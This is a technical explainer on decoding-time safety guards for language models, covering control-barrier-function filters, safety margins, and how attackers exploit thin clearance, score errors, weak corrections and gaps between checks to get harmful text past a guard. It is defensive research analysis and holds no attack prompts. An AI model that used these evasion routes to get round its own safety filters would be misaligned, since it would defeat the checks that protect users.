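# How attackers exploit the boundary of decoding-time safety guards, and what safety margins cost

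## What a decoding-time safety guard is and where its boundary lies

A decoding-time safety guard checks a large language model's output during generation and alters or stops that output when a safety score nears or crosses a limit. Decoding is the step that turns the model's probabilities into words. Because the guard runs alongside the model and doesn't require retraining it, an operator can add a guard to a finished model, adjust it, or switch it off.

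*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, sorts defences by the stage at which they act. Some screen the prompt before it reaches the model, some add safety instructions to the system prompt, some retrain the model, some intervene during decoding, and some filter the finished answer.

Screening prompts alone is wasteful, because the same prompt can draw a refusal from one model and a harmful answer from another. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested about 6,000 prompts on seven open-weight models. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from at least one model. Part of the gap comes from the labels, since many of the "malicious" prompts were attempts to slip in instructions rather than requests for harmful content. A filter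 on the finished answer has better evidence, but if the answer streams word by word, the user has already read it by the time the filter acts. Classifiers can detect much of the harm earlier. Those that Mishra and colleagues trained reached about 85 to 95% of their full-response detection performance after 30% of a response.

### The generation loop and four places to intervene

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, write this loop as a dynamical system, the kind of object that control engineers use to describe a moving vehicle. Let x(k) be the text after k new tokens, prompt included. The model G assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary:

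P(k) = G(x(k))

A selector C then picks one token, t(k) = C(P(k)), often at random, weighted by those probabilities. The loop appends the token to the text, x(k+1) = x(k) ⊕ t(k), and runs again on the longer text. The prompt is the initial state, so someone who controls only the prompt still sets the starting point for everything that follows.

A guard can act between G and C in this loop by changing the next-token probabilities. Miyaoka and Inoue's CBF-LLM gives zero probability to any token that would lower the safety score too far in one step.

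A guard can also act on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it uses to compute its probabilities. BarrierSteer, described in *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), shifts these numbers towards a region that a trained classifier classifies as safe.

A streaming classifier leaves the model's workings alone and scores the partial output as it grows. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), written for the company Astroware AI, describes a recent example, a guard that assigns a probability of harm to every token of the response.

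The guards that act least often check once per conversation turn. The neural barrier function in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) scores each new user message given the conversation so far and blocks it if the score is bad. *One Turn Too Late* instead checks the response side, to find the turn at which delivering the next response would complete something harmful.

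Real systems mix these. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at the AI company Anthropic in which a probe that uses very little compute monitors the model's hidden states throughout generation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that uses more. Systems also differ in how they respond to a bad score. *PGuard* (2026) lets the operator choose whether to report, interrupt or steer flagged content. This choice matters a lot near the boundary, because a steered response continues after being flagged and may stay close to the limit, whereas interruption ends it.

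### Score, clearance and margin

All of these guards reduce a text or a hidden state to a number, the safety score h. States with h ≥ 0 count as safe and make up the safe set, states with h < 0 count as unsafe, and the boundary is where h = 0. Clearance is the current value of h, which measures how far the state is from the boundary in units of the score. A guard with margin m tries to keep the clearance at m or more, so a guard with m = 0 tries only to keep the state in the safe set.

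Miyaoka and Inoue tested their filter using positive sentiment as a stand-in for safety. Their score is the probability that a text is positive, minus the larger of the probabilities that it is neutral or negative. A text rated 0.6 positive, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 negative would have a clearance of 0.3. The tokens that follow may use up all 0.3 if m = 0, but only 0.2 if m = 0.1.

Streaming classifiers usually give a probability of harm p instead, and a threshold turns it into a score of the same kind: h = threshold − p. The stopping rule in HaloGuard 2.0 is slightly more elaborate. It halts the response when a single token reaches 0.975, or when two tokens in a row reach 0.70. Lenin and colleagues chose the pair so that an isolated spike would not cut off a harmless answer, while a harmful answer of only one to three tokens could still trigger the guard. In score form the rule is

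h = min(0.975 − p(t), 0.70 − min(p(t−1), p(t)))

and the response continues while h stays above zero. If one token scores 0.40 and the next 0.90, the clearance is 0.075. The formula also shows what a limit means in practice: a response in which every token scored 0.69 would run to its end.

The papers are easy to misread because their vocabulary differs. Hu and colleagues reverse the sign, so that negative values are safe, and their "steering threshold" is the margin m. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, a monitor of hidden states during decoding, use "Safety Margin" for the current distance to the threshold, which is clearance. Tran and colleagues include a threshold in the definition of their safe set but set it to zero "for simplicity", which leaves no margin. *TRACE* (2026), a study of defences for multi-turn conversations, also used a threshold of zero when it ran the released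 neural barrier function as a baseline.

Clearance has no fixed relation to any measure outside the guard. An operator cannot compare a clearance of 0.3 in one system with 0.3 in another, or use either figure to work out how many words, or how large a change of wording, separate the text from the boundary.

### The score boundary and the harm boundary

A score above zero does not guarantee that a text is harmless, because the point where h reaches zero depends on how the classifier was trained, while harm depends on what a reader could do with the text.

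Let h* be the score a perfect judge of harm would give a text, and let the score error η be the largest gap between h* and the guard's score h. A guard that keeps h ≥ 0 guarantees only that h* ≥ −η. To guarantee h* ≥ 0, it has to keep h ≥ η. A margin smaller than η can therefore let some harmful text through.

When clearance is thin, an attacker can exploit even a small error in the guard's score. For example, a text that the guard holds at h = 0.01 is actually harmful if the score is 0.02 too high. If the error is large, the attacker does not need thin clearance, because a harmful text can score well above zero.

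The size of the error depends heavily on what the classifier learned. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a short refusal phrase to responses already labelled harmful, leaving the harmful content unchanged. With the phrase at the start, the verdict of the guard WildGuard-7B flipped from harmful to unharmful on 37.7% of the harmful test responses, against 0.7% when the added sentence was unrelated to refusal. The likely cause is that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in the guard's training data were labelled "unharmful". Two guards trained on more varied examples flipped on only about 5%, close to their rate with the unrelated sentences. Feng and colleagues edited the responses directly, whereas an attacker would have to get the model to write them that way, so these figures measure the error in the guard's score and not the success rate of an attack.

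Lenin and colleagues found a different shortcut in an early version of their own guard, which was in effect scoring the prompt instead of the response. When they tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. Nearly 98% of the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the response had added little information beyond the prompt during training. They trained the released version further on responses designed to correct this.

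Miyaoka and Inoue note that they trained their classifier on whole texts, so it may be inaccurate on a fragment such as "It is a". Even a perfect classifier would need a convention for fragments that could still become either safe or harmful. Lenin and colleagues mark the onset of harm, the first character of the earliest span that makes a response unsafe, and train the guard to react from there. The guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead scores the expected harm of the likely continuations, so a fragment can exceed the limit before it contains anything harmful. Two guards can therefore classify the same text differently even when both work as intended.

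The quantity h* is also unsettled. When two people labelled the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs for Mishra and colleagues, one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. They agreed on 92.6% of the pairs, but most pairs were plainly harmless, and the disagreements fall at the boundary that a guard has to set.

### The attacker's access, aims and measures of success

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, sort attackers by what they can observe, and their levels also apply to guards. An attacker with the full weights (white-box access) can compute how h responds to a change in the input and search for the change that moves it most. An attacker who sees only the scores can still measure how far each attempt was from the limit. One who sees only whether an attempt was blocked learns which side of the limit it fell on and must infer the rest from many tries. *The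 Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses "grey-box" for intermediate access, where an attacker gets partial signals such as token log-probabilities but no parameters. Full access is a realistic assumption for a guard like HaloGuard 2.0, whose weights anyone can download, but much less so for Anthropic's classifiers, whose weights are not public.

The most familiar attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce content its safety rules forbid. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker transforms a harmful request that the model would normally refuse into another prompt, and succeeds if the response fulfils the original request. The response must be compared with the original request because the new wording may hide what the attacker wanted. A prompt perturbation is a change, sometimes very small, to a prompt's wording or form that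 keeps the request's purpose. A universal jailbreak is a strategy that works on most target requests in a domain.

An attacker may also want a guard to refuse harmless text, so that the service becomes useless to its customers. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang and Xiong (2024) used full access to the weights of Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, to make it block over 97% of user requests. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), also with full access, made imperceptible changes to harmless images that caused four image-and-text guards to reject them at rates of up to 84%. Both attacks targeted guards that screen requests before generation, but a decoding-time guard with a wide margin looks vulnerable to the same kind of attack, because a wide margin puts harmless text closer to the point at which the guard acts.

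The usual measure for the first aim is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. ASR depends on who decides what counts as harmful, so percentages from different papers are rarely comparable. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful only when a grading model scores the response 5, while Cunningham and colleagues require at least half the detail that an undefended model would supply.

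ASR also measures the guard and the model together, so it can be low even when the guard does very little. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the two by counting the requests that a text guard itself blocked. When encoded attacks reached the guard exactly as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30 of 100 requests, and the model behind it refused another 34 to 44 unaided. When the harmful request arrived as an image, which a text-only guard never receives, the guard blocked none and every refusal came from the model.

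It matters even more whether the attack was built for the defence in question. An adaptive attack is optimised against the defended system itself rather than just carried over from undefended models. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, and their adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

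A guard can also fail on harmless requests by refusing them or degrading the response, which is called over-refusal. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which a guard that reacts to single words would flag. The guard in that paper wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of such prompts. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of requests in ordinary production traffic. Lenin and colleagues note that a streaming guard can also act at the wrong time, by stopping a response that would have stayed safe or by stopping a harmful one after the user has seen the harmful part.

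Raising the margin m makes the guard less likely to stop too late but more likely to stop needlessly. Whoever sets m has to decide how large it must be against an attacker who is trying to use it up, and who will bear the extra needless stops.

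## Why a guard that intervenes as little as possible lets text run up to the boundary

Miyaoka and Inoue's token filter, CBF-LLM, has no safety margin. It blocks tokens that would break its safety condition and otherwise changes the model's probabilities as little as possible. Engineers developed this kind of filter for cars and robots, to leave the driver or existing controller as much freedom as safety allows. The design also lets the text's distance from the safety boundary shrink towards zero, which follows from the mathematics of the original method.

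### A speed limit that tightens near the boundary

The goal is for a system that starts with h ≥ 0 to keep h ≥ 0 forever. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the method back to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo found the exact condition for this. For a smooth score and a system without outside inputs, the state never leaves the safe set if and only if dh/dt, the rate at which the score changes over time, is at least 0 at every point where h = 0.

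Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary, so a controller built directly on it does nothing until the state arrives there, and then has to act at once. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, warn that such controllers are discontinuous and may chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. Some earlier methods instead required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which is safe but never lets the clearance h fall. If h were the gap to the car ahead, a driver could never narrow it, however much room there was.

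The control barrier function (CBF) condition lies between these two:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

With α = 0.5 per second and a clearance of 10, the score may fall by up to 5 per second. With a clearance of 1 it may fall by only 0.5 per second, and at the boundary it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. Outside the safe set h is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and the score has to rise, hence the name "recovery rate" for α. If the score falls as fast as the condition permits at every moment, it follows the curve

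h(t) = h(0)·e^(−αt)

which gets closer and closer to zero without reaching it.

The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues replaces α·h with any increasing function of h that passes through the origin. If the safe set is closed and bounded, this more general condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so if any controller can keep the system safe, some version of the condition holds. The condition therefore rules out about as little as a safety condition can. This is good for a car, but it also means that the condition does not favor states farther from the boundary. A state with h = 0.01 is as acceptable as one with h = 10, as long as the score is not falling too fast.

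### The smallest correction lands exactly on the limit

To turn the condition into a filter, let u be the action, and suppose that it enters the dynamics linearly, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u. The score then changes at the rate

dh/dt = a + b·u

Here a = ∇h·f(x) is the rate of change with no action, b = ∇h·g(x) is the effect of each part of the action on that rate, and ∇h is the gradient of the score. The nominal action u_nom is whatever the driver or the existing controller would have done. The filter looks for the permitted action closest to it by solving a quadratic program, which is an optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints:

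minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to a + b·u ≥ −α·h

With only one constraint, the solution has a closed form. Let s = a + b·u_nom + α·h be the slack, the amount by which the nominal action satisfies the condition. Then

u = u_nom, if s ≥ 0

u = u_nom − s·bᵀ/‖b‖², if s < 0

provided that b is not zero, so that the action has some influence on the score. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, derive the formula for a nominal action of zero, and Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give it for a general nominal controller.

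Substituting the second line into a + b·u gives exactly −α·h. This is because the permitted actions fill one side of a plane, and the permitted action closest to a forbidden one lies on the plane itself. So whenever the filter corrects an action, the corrected action reduces clearance at the fastest rate the condition allows. If the nominal action keeps pushing towards harm, the system follows the exponential curve above all the way down.

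In the simplest case, the action sets dh/dt directly and the nominal action is always −1. With α = 0.5 and a starting clearance of 4, the limit is −2 at first, so the filter does nothing and the clearance drops to 2 in two seconds. The limit is then −1, and the filter begins to act. Five seconds later the clearance is about 0.16, and after another five it is about 0.013. A smaller α makes the filter act earlier and slows the descent, but the clearance still approaches zero. Acting early is the practical attraction of the method, which *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts with filters that typically intervene only at the edge of the safe set.

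The same thing happens in adaptive cruise control, the example used in the 2015 paper by Xu and colleagues. The score, h, is the distance to the car ahead in metres minus 1.8 times the following car's speed in metres per second. Suppose the car ahead drives at a steady 20 metres per second and the nominal controller keeps commanding 22. The filter lets the gap shrink towards 36 metres, where h = 0, and holds it there for as long as that command continues.

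Mestres and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a nominal controller that would, on its own, bring the system to rest at a single point inside the safe set. Adding the filter can create further resting points, all on the boundary, where h = 0. Their location does not depend on α, and some of them attract nearby states. Mestres and colleagues are concerned that a robot could get stuck at one of these points before it reaches its goal, but for a safety guard the important detail is that the points lie on the boundary.

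None of this means that the filter itself pushes the system towards the boundary. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, write the condition in a form that makes the difference clear. In the simplest case it is

dh/dt + α·h = μ, with μ ≥ 0

where μ is the slack left after filtering. If μ stays at some positive value, the clearance settles at μ/α, safely inside. Only μ = 0 takes it to zero, where, as Choi and colleagues put it, the system is "on the verge of violating safety". A harmless nominal action may leave plenty of slack. A harmful one leaves none, because the smallest possible correction is the one that brings μ up to zero and no further. A filter that insisted on more slack would keep more clearance, but it would also depart further from the nominal action.

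*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to filters for language models, which is that a text can come arbitrarily close to the threshold while remaining formally safe. These filters include one by Silvestre and colleagues that steers a transformer through its first token.

### CBF-LLM applies the condition to tokens

Text moves in steps, so the condition needs a version without rates. Replace dh/dt by the change over one token, and the condition becomes h(next) − h(now) ≥ −α·h(now). With the retention factor r = 1 − α, this is

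h(next) ≥ r·h(now)

At r = 1 the score may never fall. At r = 0 the only requirement is that the next text has h ≥ 0, so the filter is an ordinary blocklist for texts with a negative score. (Miyaoka and Inoue at one point equate r = 1 with the blocklist, but under their own formula it is r = 0.)

For values in between, each token must keep a fixed share of the current clearance, so the clearance after k tokens can be as low as r^k·h(0). With r = 0.8 and a starting clearance of 0.8, the first token can't reduce the clearance below 0.64, but after ten tokens the floor is 0.8 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.086. A retention factor therefore can't replace a margin, because the floor it sets falls with each token.

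Miyaoka and Inoue apply the condition between the model's prediction and the choice of the next token:

1. The filter sorts all tokens t by the probability P[t] that the model assigns to them, highest first.
2. Starting from the top, the filter appends each candidate to the current text and runs the classifier on the result to get h(next).
3. If h(next) ≥ r·h(now), the candidate keeps its probability. If not, its probability becomes zero.
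4. Once 30 candidates have passed, the filter stops looking and sets the rest to zero as well.
5. It divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and the system draws the next token from the new distribution Q.

The fourth step saves computing and resembles the top-K sampling that many systems use anyway. The theorem behind the filter leaves it out and considers the whole vocabulary. It concerns the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

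D(Q‖P) = Σ Q[t]·ln(Q[t]/P[t])

The sum runs over all tokens with positive probability under Q. The divergence is zero when Q and P are the same and grows as Q gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under P. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that the Q from their filter has the smallest divergence from P of all distributions that give forbidden tokens zero probability.

Every forbidden token must have probability zero, so the proof only has to find the probabilities of the permitted tokens. Setting the derivative of the divergence to zero, under the constraint that these probabilities sum to 1, gives ln(Q[t]/P[t]) the same value for every permitted token. Their probabilities are therefore all multiplied by the same factor, 1/S, where S is their total probability before filtering. The divergence is then −ln S, so the filter changes little when the model was already likely to choose a permitted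 token. The theorem requires at least one permitted token. In control theory, this requirement is part of the definition of a control barrier function, but a text classifier does not automatically meet it.

The proportional growth is what matters for clearance. Suppose the current clearance is 0.3, r = 0, and the vocabulary has only four tokens:

| Token | Probability before | Score of the next text | Permitted? | Probability after |
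|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.20 | no | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | yes | 0.60 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.60 | yes | 0.10 |

The filter removes token A and doubles the probability of the other three. Token B, which is barely permitted, is now the most likely choice, with probability 0.6. The average score of the next text is 0.162, so the text loses almost half its clearance on average in a single step. Six times out of ten, its score drops to 0.02.

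A filter designed to increase clearance could swap the probabilities of B and D, so that the text would most likely move to 0.6. But that distribution's divergence from P is about 1.59, compared with 0.69 for the one in the table, so the requirement to change as little as possible rules it out. Raising r to 0.5 would set the floor at 0.15 and block B at this step, but the filter still would not favor any token above that floor over another.

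When the quadratic program corrects an action, the result always meets the constraint with equality, so the system uses up clearance at the full permitted rate. The token filter doesn't force this, because each token has whatever score the classifier gives it. The filter gives deeper tokens no advantage over shallow ones, so how close the text comes to the boundary depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted tokens. If the likely tokens are far from the boundary, the text may stay far from it too. If a prompt has made harmful continuations likely, the most probable permitted tokens will plausibly be those that most resemble the forbidden ones, as B does in the example, but this is an assumption about language models, not a consequence of the theorem.

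Tokens can also be worse than the continuous case in one respect, because a single word can take a text under r = 0 from 0.8 to 0.01, whereas a car loses its clearance gradually.

### What the experiments measured

Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the sentiment score described earlier, in which positive text counts as safe. They used the first five tokens of 50 Reddit comments as prompts. They chose openings that scored as positive but that the unfiltered model continued with non-positive text, so the filter needed to intervene in every case. Each run generated at most 30 more tokens. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the results for naturalness and positiveness, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

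| Setting | Blocked tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| r = 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| r = 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| r = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| r = 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| r = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| r = 1 | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

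Most of the gain in positiveness comes from having any filter. The grades barely change between r = 0 and r = 0.8 and show no steady trend, and with 50 prompts the differences could easily be noise. Each token takes about a fifth longer than without a filter.

At r = 1, positiveness jumps to 0.660, but the filter rejects about 350 candidates for every token added to the text, and generation takes almost five times as long as with no filter. The text also gets strange, and one sample turned into a string of cheerful hashtags. The classifier is a version of RoBERTa, a language model for analysing text, that was trained on Twitter posts, which may be why hashtags kept the score rising so easily. Miyaoka and Inoue conclude that r should be somewhere between 0 and 1. Their figures are a good reason to avoid r = 1 but little reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.

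The prompts in this test were ordinary comments, and nobody tried to find wording that would defeat the filter. The developers trained the classifier on whole texts, but it had to score fragments at every step, and a small error there is enough to admit a token like B. The table doesn't report how close the texts came to h = 0, so it cannot confirm or refute the claim that clearance runs out.

In *CBF-LLM*, an earlier version of the work, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) plotted the score token by token. They generated 100 texts from a single opening, a compliment that ends in "but" and so invites a negative turn. With r = 0, they report, the filter keeps the score positive but "frequently selects tokens near h = 0". This is consistent with the four-token example, but it is thin evidence because the remark describes one plotted run for one opening. In another plot, the scores clustered around two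 values both without a filter and with r = 0, but around one value with r = 0.7.

In the same 2024 experiment, the filter blocked about 210 tokens per text with r = 0, but only 138 with r = 0.2 and 162 with r = 0.7. This is possibly because fewer candidates would cross the boundary when the text stays away from it, so a stricter condition can mean less interference overall. The later test doesn't settle this, because r = 0.2 and r = 0.6 blocked fewer tokens than r = 0, while r = 0.4 and r = 0.8 blocked more.

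### Looking several tokens ahead

The single-token filter can also be too strict. A sentence that opens with a criticism and ends with a compliment is positive as a whole, but the filter may block its first half. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tested a version that looks three tokens ahead. It samples three-token continuations from the model, keeps those with h(next) ≥ r·h(now) after the third token, and repeats this until it has K candidates. Then it picks one, giving more weight to those to which the model assigns higher probability. The score may fall below zero partway through a continuation, since the filter checks only the end.

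They compared CBF-LLM, at r = 0.2, with blockwise best-of-K, which samples K continuations and takes the one with the highest score. Best-of-K does nearly the opposite of CBF-LLM. It always picks the candidate with the most clearance but sets no minimum, so if all K candidates are bad, it outputs a bad one.

| K | Non-positive texts, CBF-LLM | Non-positive texts, best-of-K | Naturalness, CBF-LLM | Naturalness, best-of-K | Seconds per token, CBF-LLM | Seconds per token, best-of-K |
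|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 0.722 | 0.592 | 0.157 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0% | 2% | 0.718 | 0.695 | 0.333 | 0.655 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.727 | 0.701 | 0.419 | 1.05 |

A floor is clearly more reliable than a preference for high scores when there are few candidates. With five candidates, the two methods are equally reliable on this measure, and the preference makes the text only slightly less natural. The experiment did not combine them, but a filter could have a floor and also favour the higher-scoring candidates above it.

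The naturalness grades are about twice those in the first table, and higher even than the grades for unfiltered text there, so the two sets are probably not comparable. The selection rule may also raise the grades, because the filter weights candidates by probability after the model has already sampled them by probability, which favours conventional phrasing. This double weighting also means that this version no longer makes the smallest possible change to the model's distribution.

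### Why the last bit of clearance matters

Clearance from the threshold matters because the score contains errors, and near the threshold even a small error can change the decision. Ball and Haupt (2025) formalize this in *Don't Walk the Line* with a small theorem about a model whose finished answers pass through a filter. As the estimated probability of harm rises, showing an answer loses value and blocking it gains value. If the threshold is where the two values are equal, the system does worst at the threshold, because the better of the two decisions is worth least there.

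They argue that training a model to avoid being filtered can have the same effect as minimal intervention, because it rewards answers that just pass and so moves the model's output towards the cutoff. To counter this, they add a reward for distance from the threshold, |p − 0.5|, where p is the classifier's probability of harm. Across four models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, this training lowered the harmfulness of what users would see, as graded by another language model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the grade fell from 0.19 to 0.04. Helpfulness rose or stayed about the same, with a small and statistically insignificant drop for the largest model.

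These comparisons are with the original models, not with models trained only to slip past the filter, so they support the remedy more directly than the diagnosis. The remedy also has to change for a decoding-time guard. Ball and Haupt reward clearly harmful answers as well as clearly harmless ones, because a filter can easily reject the harmful ones. A guard that steers a response while the user is reading it needs distance from the boundary on the safe side only, and it can't get that distance while following the rule of changing the model's output as little as possible.

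## How a changed prompt acts on a guard near its boundary

Most attackers control only the prompt, but it gives them influence over nearly everything in the guard's safety condition, because it remains part of the text that the model continues and the guard scores. For a filter that corrects an action u, the condition is

a + b·u ≥ −α·h

where a is the rate at which the score changes with no action and b·u is the effect of the action. An altered prompt can undermine the condition in five places:

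| Where the prompt acts | What changes in the condition | What would absorb it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | h(0), which the guarantee assumes is at least zero | A minimum clearance before generation begins |
| Score | h, which is wrong by up to η | A margin m of at least η |
| Model's tendencies | a, which falls, perhaps further than the guard assumes | A reserve on the required rate |
| Correction | b·u, which is smaller than the guard assumes | A reserve that grows with the size of b |
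| Gap between checks | The condition holds only at the moments of checking | Clearance for the largest drop between checks, or a delay before text is shown |

### How each entry point works

The proof that a guarded text stays safe holds only if the text starts safe. If the prompt already scores below zero, the condition requires only a gradual recovery. With r = 0.8 and a start at −0.4, the token filter allows the next text to score −0.32, and after five tokens the score may still be about −0.13, by which time a short harmful answer could be complete. The guarantee covers a prompt that starts barely above zero, but the floor r^k·h(0) is then close to zero from the first token. In the filter that Singh and colleagues propose, the score also must not be falling too fast at the start. An operator can check both requirements before generation begins, but Singh and colleagues do not say what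 to do with a prompt that fails. In a conversation, each turn starts from all the earlier text, so small permitted steps in earlier turns can produce a bad start in a later one.

A prompt can also make the classifier score the text incorrectly. A margin larger than η covers this error if η measures the gap between the classifier's score and actual harm. Singh and colleagues use the same calculation, but their η measures the gap between a classifier and the smooth approximation they replace it with, so their margin doesn't cover the classifier's own errors.

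If the guard also uses its reading of the state to choose a correction, an error in that reading also causes an error in the correction. For this reason, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, treat an error in the estimated state as an error in the action. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) instead requires an action that is safe for every state consistent with the reading. Nanayakkara and colleagues object that such an action may not exist, even where an ordinary control barrier function does. The equivalent for a text guard would be an ambiguous request for which no continuation is safe under every interpretation, which leaves only refusal.

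The third entry point is the model itself, since a jailbreak usually has to make harmful continuations more likely, which lowers a. If the guard uses the new value, it applies a larger correction and the condition still holds, but the text uses up clearance at the full permitted rate. In a token filter, the larger correction also moves the output further from the model's own distribution. If the permitted tokens had a total probability of only 1% before filtering, the filter multiplies each token's probability by 100, and the divergence is 4.6, compared with 0.69 in the earlier four-token example. The answer then consists of words that were very unlikely under the model's own distribution.

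A token filter has one advantage here: it scores each candidate text directly, so it doesn't have to predict *a*. A guard that steers hidden states needs a model of how those states evolve, and an unusual prompt may produce behaviour that this model doesn't capture. Singh and colleagues sketch how large a reserve would be needed to cover this error. If the assumed dynamics are wrong by at most some amount, the score's rate of change is wrong by at most that amount times the steepest slope of the score. They don't claim a theorem for this case, partly because their correction doesn't directly affect this part of the error.

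The fourth entry point is easiest to see in the simple system from before, where the action sets dh/dt directly, the nominal action is always −1 and α = 0.5. Suppose only 80% of each correction takes effect. At the boundary, the filter adds 1 to stop the fall, but only 0.8 takes effect, so the score keeps falling and settles at −0.5. If a different prompt doubles the push to −2, the score settles at −1. A stronger push requires a larger correction, which falls short by a larger amount, so a buffer big enough for mild prompts is too small for strong ones.

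Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the error in the action never exceeds a fixed δ. They then require extra progress equal to the largest effect such an error could have, which is ‖b‖·δ for the simple condition above. The guarantee depends on whether δ really bounds the error.

Evidence from steering vectors suggests that the bound could be hard to establish. A steering vector is a fixed direction that an operator adds to a model's hidden states to encourage or suppress a behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the one intended. When the effect is reversed, b·u has the wrong sign and a larger correction makes things worse. *Understanding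 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that the vectors also carry over poorly to new contexts, such as a changed prompt. *BarrierSteer* (2026) computes a new correction as the text develops instead of adding a fixed vector, so these results are a reason to test its corrections under attack but don't prove that they fail.

The last entry point is the time between checks, because a controller that checks the condition at intervals doesn't protect the system in between. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Tan, Daş and colleagues, 2024) proves that a buffer is large enough if it is at least the product of the score's steepest slope, the system's highest speed and the interval between checks. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) calls a bound of this kind the "controller margin" and aims to keep it small,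 because a larger margin forces a larger correction.

For text, the equivalent buffer is the largest drop in score per token times the number of tokens between checks. If one token can lower the score by 0.05 and the guard checks every 20 tokens, the buffer has to be 1, the whole range of a probability. Unlike a car, a text guard can also hold the output back until the verdict arrives. The guard in Yu, Wang and colleagues' *SentGuard* (2026) checks one sentence while the model writes the next, and releases only sentences that have passed. For token-by-token guards, *Predict, Don't React* divides the guard's time per decision by the model's time per token. If this ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token would reach the user. If it is above 1, the operator can hold tokens back, but the text then appears at the guard's speed.

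Frequent checks don't help if the score reacts late. The streaming guard in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) classifies every token, but Yu and colleagues found that on WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, it caught 34% of unsafe responses within the first sentence and 67% within six. SentGuard, which checks far less often, caught 83% and 94%, with a similar rate of false alarms (4.5% against 4.0%).

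### How far the input has to move

Suppose that the score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. To bring the score from h down to zero, an attacker then has to change the input by at least

h/L

With L = 4, this minimum is 0.005 at a clearance of 0.02 and 0.075 at a clearance of 0.3, so the second text can withstand any change up to fifteen times as large. By the same formula, a margin m guarantees that no change smaller than m/L can take a text across the boundary. Larger changes don't always cross it. Even at a clearance of 0.02, a change of 0.005 may have no effect if it is in a harmless direction.

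The formal version of this idea comes from research on image classifiers. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced the training method TRADES, consider an attacker who can change each input by at most a distance ε. The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The robust error is the share that are wrong already or that the attacker can make wrong, so

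robust error = natural error + boundary error

Every input that fails under attack was either misclassified before the attack or classified correctly but too close to the boundary, so these two groups account for all failures without overlap.

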